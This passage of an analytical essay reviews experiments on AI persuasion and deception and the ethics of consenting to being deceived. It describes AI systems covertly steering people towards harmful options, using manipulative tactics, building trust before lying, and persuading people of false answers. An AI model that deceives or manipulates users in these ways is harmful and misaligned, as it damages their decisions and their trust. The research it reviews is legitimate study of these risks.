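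The explanation may not apply to requests for money, because the researchers slowed the AI only in conversations about policy. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures. A slowed AI might therefore lose its advantage in a policy debate but keep it when asking for money.

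Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This somewhat supports the premise that deception hides errors that would otherwise lead people to correct their forecasts, although many of the false claims may have been unintentional.

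Failing to notice false claims would matter less if people could predict how much an AI would influence them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask participants to predict this before the conversations, so their results cannot show whether people can. The comparison with debaters does not settle the question either, because people may be just as bad at predicting how much an ordinary salesman would influence them. If so, the AI's greater skill would make the mistake more serious but would not cause it.

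### Whether the AI wins by modelling the individual

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people worry will make AI persuasive, had only a small effect in the largest test. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 19 models and 76,977 people in Britain, and tried three ways of tailoring. One put the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it into the model's instructions. The other two used that information, along with nine facts such as age and party, to train the model or to select its replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

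An earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues seems to contradict this. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information. But the comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it does not show how much the information contributed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which tests personalised AI advice, describes the evidence on personalisation as mixed. The evidence is also limited, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

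A game experiment helps explain why the results differ. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked humans and OpenAI's model o3 to steer another player towards one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. To choose the right facts, the persuader had to know what the other player already knew and valued. In some games the researchers supplied this information, and in others the persuader had to find it out by asking.

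The other player was first a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. When o3 had to discover what the program knew and valued, it succeeded in 6% of games, compared with 29% for human persuaders. When the researchers supplied this information, o3 succeeded in 65% and humans in 22%. The researchers then replaced the program with real people who acted on their own preferences. Without the information, o3 did about as well as human persuaders (43% compared with 37%), though it rarely asked the other player anything and supplied many facts instead. With the information, o3 succeeded in 94% of games and human persuaders in 54%.

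The 94% comes from only 18 games, and the researchers had excluded more than half of the experiment's games because the players' first choices did not match their stated preferences. Under looser exclusion rules, it is uncertain whether having the information helped o3, but its lead over humans who had the same information remains. This suggests that o3 was poor at working out what someone thinks but good at using a description of it. If so, the fraud trainee's risk depends heavily on what information the AI has about her. An assistant with years of her correspondence has far more information than the few survey answers that added less than half a point in the 2025 experiments, and nobody has measured how much the extra information would add.

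An AI might also adjust to a person's reactions during the conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the wearer's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer the wearer's state of mind and adapt its tone. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of these conversations and in 26% of the others. The sample is very small. The chatbot had neither the data nor the instructions in the other conversations, so the difference may come from the style that the instructions produced. The chatbot asked fewer questions when it had both, and may have sounded more confident.

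### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans', although one might expect it to if the AI had only overwhelmed people with text.

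Studies that followed up sooner found that more of the effect survived. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured a chatbot's effect on American attitudes to immigration and found that a little over half of it remained after five weeks. The models and issues differ, so these figures do not establish a single rate of decline, but in each case much of the effect was gone within weeks.

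A mistaken belief usually does more harm the longer a person holds it and acts on it, so the harm is limited if the persuasion fades. Fading helps much less once someone has made a payment or signed a contract. If the trainee transfers £500 at noon, the money is gone even if she no longer sees any reason for the payment by evening. Her loss depends on how persuasive the message was when she acted.

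In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later and could again give some of it to Save the Children. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave, but the charity still had the first donations. None of these studies followed up sooner than a month later, so they cannot show whether someone who wanted to pay in the afternoon would still want to the next morning.

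Even for beliefs, the fading of political opinions may be a poor guide to how long belief in a private falsehood lasts. People hear arguments on both sides of a public issue, and these can weaken the effect of one conversation. The trainee may never hear anyone contradict a false story about what her sister said behind her back, and an assistant she uses every day could repeat it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effects, since the follow-up only measured what remained of the effects of conversations months earlier.

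### The case against very strong AI persuasion

Sceptics argue that political persuasion depends on reaching people as well as convincing them. In 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos once people were paying attention. They estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But a campaign can easily buy more advertising, and it has no comparable way to get millions of voters to discuss politics with a chatbot.

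Part of this case is already out of date. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models and 19,145 people. On one immigration policy, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Some of the difference may come from the format, since the video lasted a minute at most and the chatbots held a conversation. They also found that instructions to use facts made GPT models less persuasive, which suggests that more information does not help every system persuade.

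Other parts of the case have held up better. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve at scale. The fall from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp is consistent with that. Larger models may not be much more persuasive either. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the leading ones would be only about 3.2 pp more persuasive. According to some theories of communication, there is also a limit to how far anyone can be persuaded. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 pp because of how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage, so an AI can become noticeably more persuasive without becoming larger.

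These arguments mostly concern elections, where a persuader has to reach millions of people and keep them persuaded until they vote. The difficulty of reaching people does not protect the fraud trainee, because she has agreed to receive the messages and reads them every day. She could also suffer a loss from a single message that she believes for ten minutes. A limit on how far people can be persuaded would help her more, but we can't infer much about the worst cases from an average. An AI that moves opinion by 13 percentage points on average might shift everyone slightly or a few people a great deal.

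## Shoppers and voters who were warned beforehand

People who agree to be deceived know that someone will try. If this warning also helps them resist, the AI's skill matters less. Two experiments from 2026 tested warnings about persuasive chatbots. A warning made little visible difference to people choosing a book, but a similar one roughly halved the change in people's political attitudes.

### A chatbot with books to sell

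Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose one from a large catalogue. Software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and someone picking blindly would choose a sponsored one 20% of the time.

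Some participants used a search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. One version of the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, while the others had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
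| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The warned participants learned at the start that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those products. They chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than people who talked to the unlabelled chatbot. That difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Participants were also not randomly assigned between the two versions, because the unlabelled one ran in January and the labelled one in February.

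After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the chatbot had favoured. Their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

The average score therefore depends on how many people noticed bias and how accurately they identified the sponsored books. With the unlabelled persuading chatbot, only 22.3% noticed bias, but on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9%. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, the share who reported bias was not clearly higher than on the search page. Hiding the aim also made the chatbot less persuasive, though it still got far more people to choose sponsored books than the search page did.

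The score of 35.1% doesn't show that two thirds of the shoppers missed the labels in front of them. The question was about bias, and a shopper who saw the labels may have answered no because the chatbot seemed open about its advertising.

The labels may also have drawn attention to the wrong books, since a label on one book gives shoppers no reason to doubt a lukewarm description of another. Salvi and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found that people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had made the alternatives sound worse, either by adding caveats or by describing them without enthusiasm. These descriptions predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored book did, although the researchers did not vary them experimentally.

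Outright false claims about books were rare, so the shoppers' choices are mainly evidence about persuasion. But the unlabelled chatbots concealed that they were promoting anything, which was deception if it left shoppers believing that the advice was impartial. The researchers told these chatbots that users had "fully consented to being deceived", but the participants had only told the recruitment site that they were willing to join studies involving deception. This was very thin second-order consent, because it didn't specify what the deception might be or how often it succeeds.

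### What the debriefing added

After choosing, participants could keep their book or swap it for $1. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. Among people who had talked to the unlabelled persuading chatbot, the share who kept their book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. It fell by almost as much in the warned group, 5.0 points, but by only 1.2 points among people who had used the search page. If people had already learned everything that mattered to them from the warning, the debriefing should have changed few minds. They seem to have learned something new from it, perhaps that the chatbot's descriptions were part of the promotion.

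Of the roughly 152 people who had kept a book after talking to the unlabelled persuading chatbot, 26, or about one in six, gave it up after the debriefing. The fall looks small when averaged over everyone because most people had already taken the dollar.

Salvi and colleagues think the chatbot created real conviction, because people it had persuaded kept their books about as often as other participants did. Another possible explanation is that many participants did not care much about the books. Around six in ten preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average.

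### A warning before a political conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026) found a larger benefit from a warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans rated their political attitudes, talked to a chatbot instructed to change them, and rated them again. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and was about housing policy. The second used Grok 4.5, and each person discussed one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage.

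Before the conversation, some participants read a short general warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group also read which side the chatbot would argue for.

Across both experiments, warned participants' attitudes changed 48.1% less than the others' did, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. In the second experiment, a general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and a warning that named the chatbot's side reduced it by 3.5, which was no detectable difference. This may be because a chatbot that argues openly reveals its side within a message or two.

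The warned participants became harder to persuade, but the warning did not detectably reduce their trust in generative AI. This bears on Korsgaard's doubt about advance consent, that someone who has agreed to be lied to may stop trusting the liar. However, these participants had not agreed to any lies.

### Half or a quarter

Orchinik and Rand also pooled their results in points instead of percentages. The warning reduced attitude change by 2.06 points, while unwarned participants moved by 8.42 points on average. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 24%, half the headline figure.

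An example with invented numbers shows how the same data can produce both:

| | Change without a warning | Reduction from the warning | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 4 points | 2 points | 50% |
| Topic B | 16 points | 4 points | 25% |

Suppose the results for topic A are much more precise, so it gets nine times the weight of topic B. The weighted average of the two shares is then 47.5%, and the weighted average reduction is 2.2 points. But the change without a warning differs greatly between the topics. When results vary this much, the usual pooling method gives the topics more equal weight, so the average change without a warning is about 10 points. Dividing 2.2 by 10 gives 22%, which is lower than the true share for either topic.

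Something similar probably happened in the real data. The warning's effect did not vary detectably between topics, so its average depended mostly on the most precise results. The change without a warning varied a great deal, and its average is a poor number to divide by because the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 16.34 points. The 48.1% is therefore the better estimate of the proportion removed, while the 2.06 points show that the amounts were small.

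Both percentages may also understate the benefit. The chatbot usually argued against a participant's starting view, so if someone with an extreme first rating drifted back towards the middle for no particular reason, that drift counted as movement in the chatbot's direction. A warning would not prevent it. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair because the researchers assigned the warnings at random.

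### Why the warnings worked differently

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Active persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points compared with listing the sponsored book first. The warning and labels removed 5.7 of those points, or 17%. At the most favourable end of the interval, they would have removed 15.2 points, or 44%, which is within the range Orchinik and Rand reported. The book experiment is therefore consistent with a warning that has no effect and with one about as effective as theirs.

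If the difference is real, the tasks may explain it. Recognising an attempt to persuade can prompt people to think of counterarguments, as Wei and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work. Wood and Quinn (2003), who pooled much of that research in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, found that people generally resisted an appeal better if they had been expecting it. Someone discussing the minimum wage has probably heard both sides and has some replies ready, while a shopper looking at five unfamiliar novels has little knowledge to argue from.

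Voters were also told how a chatbot might mislead them, by selecting and emphasising information, whereas shoppers were told that the chatbot would promote some books and which ones. The chatbot influenced shoppers largely by neglecting the other books, so an explanation of its methods might have helped them more than the labels did.

Another difference is that the political experiments relied mostly on ratings and the book experiment on a choice. Wei and colleagues report that disclosing AI involvement more often changes how people rate content than what they select or share, which fits the pattern here.

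Participants in both experiments had little at stake. A shopper who took the chatbot's advice got a book that was on average as good as any other, so she had little reason to resist even if she could have. The fraud trainee would have a much stronger reason to resist, and might make better use of a warning. But the participants in both experiments received their warning shortly before a single conversation and knew which conversation it applied to. The trainee would have to remember hers for a month and apply it to messages that seem to come from her bank or her cousin.

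### Recognising influence and moving anyway

A warning may help people notice persuasion without helping them resist it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* reports an experiment in which 240 people with stock market experience ranked three drug companies as investments, discussed them with a chatbot, and ranked them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had fixed in advance. No real money was involved, and the evidence could support any order.

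For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to details such as their job, income and household. Of these, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, rating the chatbot's influence at 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among the others. But they did not rate the chatbot detectably higher on trustworthiness or on how likely it was to be right.

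The researchers conclude that recognising influence is not the same as resisting it. Their results support this less firmly than they seem to, because participants rated the chatbot's influence only after ranking the companies a second time. By then, someone who had changed her ranking was right to say that the chatbot had influenced her. To test whether recognition protects people, researchers would have to compare those who recognise the influence in time to resist it with those who don't. The experiment does suggest that people can report influence fairly well afterwards, but that is too late to help them decide whether to consent.

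*Annie, Are You Okay?* also describes three earlier experiments. Telling people that an AI had written and personalised a message did not eliminate its effect in one, nor did warnings about a biased writing assistant eliminate its effect on users' attitudes in another. Both results are consistent with Orchinik and Rand, whose warning also left much of the effect in place. In the third, labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not reduce their influence. But that label identified the writer, and readers could believe it without suspecting that the message was one-sided.

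### Whether people know how easily they are swayed

A warning could also help people estimate their risk, but neither Salvi and colleagues nor Orchinik and Rand asked participants to predict how much the chatbot would sway them. For consent, this is the main gap in both experiments, because someone can resist better after a warning and still badly misjudge the remaining risk.

Older research suggests such forecasts would be too optimistic. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught people to recognise advertisements that misuse authority, for example by dressing a model as an expert. The training worked best when the researchers first showed participants that one of these advertisements had fooled them. Telling them they were vulnerable helped less, probably because people assume such warnings are meant for someone else.

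In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described a related tendency for people to expect mass communication to influence others more than themselves. They may be overestimating other people's susceptibility, so this tendency alone does not show that they underestimate their own.

Douglas and Sutton (2008) separated the two possibilities in *The Hidden Impact of Conspiracy Theories*. Students read conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana, then estimated how much the material had changed their own views and their classmates' views. Their estimates for their classmates were about right, but they underestimated the change in themselves. They were judging the effect of something they had already read, and a forecast might be more or less accurate. Still, the result suggests a simple improvement to a consent form. The form could ask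 the fraud trainee how many people like her the AI would deceive, instead of how likely she is to be deceived, and she could take the answer as her own forecast.

These studies fit the earlier suspicion that people misjudge ordinary persuaders too, though none of them involved AI. Someone who always puts her risk of being deceived at 10% is nearly right about a clumsy fraudster but greatly underestimates the risk from an expert one.

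People also find it hard to judge their own risk of being persuaded from what they know about themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, scores on a questionnaire about persuadability were only weakly and inconsistently related to how much an AI persuaded people. Experts in physics, logic and probability were no more resistant than others when the AI argued about their own subject. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

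Experience may matter more in some fields. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 52.0% of less experienced investors changed their ranking, compared with 38.6% of more experienced ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

A larger version of the bank study could test people's forecasts and compare an AI deceiver with a human one. Suppose 1,200 volunteers give second-order consent to a week of fake bank messages, with their losses capped at a few pounds. Researchers randomly split them into three groups of 400. A human fraud expert writes the messages for one group, and an AI writes them for the other two. The researchers tell one of the AI groups that the AI has deceived half of an earlier set of volunteers.

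Before the first message, each volunteer states her chance of believing at least one fake. At the end of the week, before the debriefing, the researchers ask which messages she believed. They ask about belief because a person can be deceived by a fake message without acting on it. All the numbers below are invented.

| Who wrote the messages | Told the AI's past success rate | Average forecast | Deceived | Gap |
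|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | No | 15% | 20% | 5 pp |
| AI | No | 15% | 50% | 35 pp |
| AI | Yes | 40% | 48% | 8 pp |

These results would support the premise that people are worse at predicting how much a deceiver will sway them when it is much more capable than they are. People made the same forecast for both opponents, which was nearly right for the human expert but far too low for the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI can out-persuade human experts, but only a comparison with the human expert group would show whether people are also worse at predicting AI's effect on them.

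The last row would also limit how far the argument reaches, because telling people the AI's success rate nearly closes the gap.

However, the average forecast can be close to the actual rate even when individual forecasts are far off. Suppose half the people in the last row forecast 20% and the other half 60%, and the AI deceives 47% of the first half and 49% of the second. The average forecast is still 40%, and the AI still deceives 48% overall. But the individual forecasts barely predict who will be deceived, and someone who forecast 20% has accepted more than twice the risk they expected.

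The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, picks up this problem. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the person is deceived and 0 if she is not. Lower scores are better:

- People who forecast 20%: 0.47 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.53 × (0 − 0.2)² ≈ 0.32
- People who forecast 60%: 0.49 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.51 × (0 − 0.6)² ≈ 0.26

The group's score is about 0.29. It would have been 0.25 if everyone had repeated the 50% they were told. In this example, people made their forecasts worse by adjusting the published rate to suit their opinion of themselves.

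The researchers would need two more groups. One would receive the AI's messages without making a forecast, because forecasting may put people on their guard. The other would go through a practice round in which the AI deceives them and a person then explains how. If the finding by Sagarin and colleagues carries over to AI, people who have just learned that they were deceived should forecast better than people who have only read a percentage.

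## Experiments in which the AI was told to mislead

Apart from the shopping chatbot that hid its aim, the AI systems described so far were not told to mislead anyone. Other researchers have told an AI to mislead people and measured how often it succeeded.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3, in which participants could read the AI's messages but not reply. The 1,192 American participants first rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw the AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong, and some participants also saw a reason for each verdict. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added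 another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

The title's claim comes from a comparison that the researchers had not planned. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that someone who already believes a true headline has more room to change her rating when the AI disagrees with her than when it agrees.

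### A quiz with a dishonest partner

Later experiments let people argue back. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people take a ten-question quiz that paid them for correct answers. Each question had two options, and the topics ranged from trivia to short-term forecasts, such as whether petrol would be cheaper on a given day. Some people worked alone. The rest exchanged messages with a partner, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

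| Partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's deception lowered quiz-takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points compared with working alone (95% interval about 10 to 20). Deception by human partners lowered it by 7.8 points (interval about 3 to 13). Quiz-takers chose the wrong answer that Claude recommended 45.7% of the time, but this overstates Claude's success, because people working alone were wrong about 30% of the time.

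This is direct evidence that an AI can deceive people more effectively than humans who are paid to do it. However, the humans were ordinary online participants, not experienced fraudsters. They also wrote about 14 words per question to Claude's 70, so some of Claude's lead may come from writing more, as it did against the champion debaters. Liu and colleagues found that words expressing total certainty, such as "completely" and "definitely", predicted success better than length did. But they did not vary the wording experimentally, so something else that accompanied those words may have made Claude convincing.

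In a second study, DeepSeek v3 reduced quiz-takers' accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8% when it argued for wrong answers. It misled them more often than human partners had in the first study (34.7% compared with 28.2%, on question types common to both). That comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Both models date from 2024, so the results may understate what newer ones can do.

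### Assistants with a hidden aim

An AI can also deceive someone without saying much that is false, by letting them think it is on their side. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI assistant. Some chose products, and others decided how to handle an emotional problem such as a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

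One group talked to a neutral assistant that tried to help. A second group's assistant had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third group's had the same kind of aim plus a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. For the financial scenarios, the main results give 61.4% and 28.3%, a difference of 33.1 points, but the abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a difference of 26.5 points. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the study had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether a person with the same aim would have done as well.

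The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched to a harmful option, but it may have made the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only a hidden aim. Nobody had asked them about motives, so more may have noticed without saying so. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten mentioned such signs with either assistant.

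In every group, at least 75.6% of participants still said the assistants were helpful. This supports the premise that deception hides the errors people would need to notice to correct their forecasts. Someone whose assistant steered her towards a bad choice may remember the conversation as useful and trust the assistant more next time.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in a much larger study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their views on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements.

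The comparison group read cards that favoured one side. The other two groups talked to Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving them in a particular direction. Its instructions for one group were to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and for the other, not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

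Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between how often a model tries to manipulate people (its propensity) and how well those attempts work (its efficacy). They argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to get around their reasoning, and that it does further harm if it succeeds and they make a worse decision. A model can be high in one measure and low in the other. For example, a model that tries to manipulate people in 1% of conversations and succeeds in half of those attempts would mislead five people in every thousand. So would a model that tries in half of its conversations and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, though it would attempt manipulation fifty times as often.

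To measure propensity, the researchers used another AI model to check Gemini's messages about policy for eight manipulative techniques. Gemini used at least one in 30.3% of messages when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet both versions of Gemini changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, with no detectable difference between the two versions. Both also made people more willing to sign a petition, but not detectably more willing to donate.

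The other topics gave different results. In finance, both versions were better than the cards at getting people to change sides and stake their bonus. The manipulative version did better than the other only at strengthening views people already leaned towards. In health, only the manipulative version got more people to change sides than the cards did, and neither version had a detectable effect on people's behaviour. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. A success rate from conversations about food supplements would be of little use to the fraud trainee in forecasting her own risk.

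People changed their minds less if Gemini had appealed to fear or guilt, and more if it had disparaged other people. This analysis was exploratory and doesn't show that the techniques caused these differences. Gemini may, for example, have appealed to guilt mostly when someone was already resisting.

The study's measure of efficacy counts every change of mind in the intended direction, including those prompted by a good argument, so it doesn't show how many people Gemini deceived. Separating efficacy from propensity, which is how often the AI tries to manipulate people, is still useful for thinking about consent. An ordinary user's risk depends on both. The trainee has asked the AI to deceive her, so it is certain to try, and her risk depends on how often it succeeds. If the company tells her only that its model rarely tries to manipulate anyone, she learns almost nothing about her risk during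 her month of training.

### Whether lies work as well as the truth

In the quiz, Claude's deception seems at first to have been slightly more powerful than its honesty. It reduced accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 when it argued for right ones. But people working alone already got 70.2% of the questions right. Honest advice could therefore add at most 29.8 points, while deception could remove as many as 70.2:

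- Honest advice: 12.2 ÷ 29.8 ≈ 41% of the possible gain
- Deceptive advice: 15.1 ÷ 70.2 ≈ 22% of the possible loss

By this measure, telling the truth worked about twice as well as misleading people. The human partners showed a similar pattern, producing 26% of the possible gain when they told the truth and 11% of the possible loss when they misled.

How much a person already knows seems to matter a great deal. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered 30 hard questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. On the last of the five, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. In the first experiment, this was a question the participant had been very unsure about. GPT-4.5 persuaded participants 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it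 argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance.

A later experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers on questions that people felt sure about, with an average confidence of 90%. GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for true answers and 63% when it argued for false ones. The human advisers persuaded them 65% and 33% of the time. The humans were clearly more persuasive when they argued for true answers, but the difference for GPT-5 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment was too small to show whether the truth matters less to an AI's success than to a person's.

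Later work suggests that an AI's lies persuade about as well as the truth when people know little about the subject, and less well when they have relevant knowledge. It does not support a general rule that deceptive AI is more convincing than honest AI. The trainee may know enough to doubt a false story about her sister, but she probably can't judge a false claim about her bank's new security procedure. Feeling knowledgeable may not help her. In the headline experiment, people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines when a deceptive explanation came with them.

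### What feedback changed

The experiments with the adviser also tested whether people learn to judge a deceiver from experience. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued either only for right answers or only for wrong ones. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not.

The clearest test randomly assigned students to receive this feedback or not. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the false answer. The researchers estimated that fewer than 3% would have switched by chance. The table shows how many students the AI talked out of the right answer.

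| The AI's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference, and an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded almost half of the students. With feedback, students trusted the consistently wrong AI much less. This is good evidence that people can learn to judge a bad adviser, but they need someone to tell them when it has misled them. A single debriefing at the end of the trainee's month would come too late to help her during it.

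Feedback could also make students easier to mislead. When the AI had been right four times and then argued for a falsehood, it persuaded 67% of the students who had received feedback and 38% of those who had not. Each group had about 50 students, so each figure could be off by around 13 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Students had learned that the AI had been right, but they could not tell from this what it would do next. An AI could exploit this by building trust before it begins to manipulate, although here the researchers decided when it would lie. The trainee's assistant already has a long record of useful answers, so if she asks it whether a message from her bank is genuine, she may believe its answer for the same reason the students did.

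A record of correct answers may help an AI persuade people more than it helps a human adviser. In the experiment with human advisers, all participants received feedback. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people on the last question when its earlier answers had all been right, and 55% when half had been wrong. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, which were not detectably different.

Knowing little about a subject also weakened the benefit of feedback. In the first experiment, after giving four wrong answers that were each corrected, GPT-4.5 still persuaded 61% of students to switch answers on a question they were unsure about. The researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance. Students in that group had noticed that the adviser was often wrong but could not tell why. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated honest error 5.7 as an explanation and instructions to mislead 5.9.

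Quiz-takers seem to have learned without being told the answers. They became less likely to follow Claude into a wrong answer as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their willingness to follow its correct advice did not clearly change. Some questions were easy, such as whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. When Claude argued for an answer that a quiz-taker knew was wrong, she could tell that its advice was unreliable. After confidently rejecting a wrong answer that Claude had argued for, quiz-takers followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Students in the adviser experiments had got only about half of the questions right, so they had fewer chances to notice that the adviser was misleading them. People would have no such chances with an AI that lied only about things they couldn't check.

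### What the participants had agreed to

Most of these participants had agreed to take part in a study, which is different from agreeing to be deceived. Danry and colleagues told people that the research concerned their attitudes towards information and AI, and revealed the deceptive feedback at the end. The Google DeepMind study used cover stories, so people in the finance task, for example, believed they were testing an investment platform. An ethics committee supervised the study and participants had to pass a quiz on the debriefing, but neither safeguard amounts to consent to the deception.

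In the quiz, Claude's instructions overstated what quiz-takers had consented to. Claude was told that the quiz-taker had "provided full consent to play along" and knew that her partner might be steering her towards a wrong answer. Quiz-takers were told only that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Someone could reasonably take that as a warning only about mistakes.

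The experiments with the adviser came closest to second-order consent. The consent form said that the study required some deception and promised a full debriefing, and the instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct. But neither told participants that the adviser would deceive them, or how often it might succeed. They may have thought the form meant only that the researchers had disguised the study's purpose. Their uncertainty about whether the adviser had made honest mistakes suggests that many had not understood what they were agreeing to.

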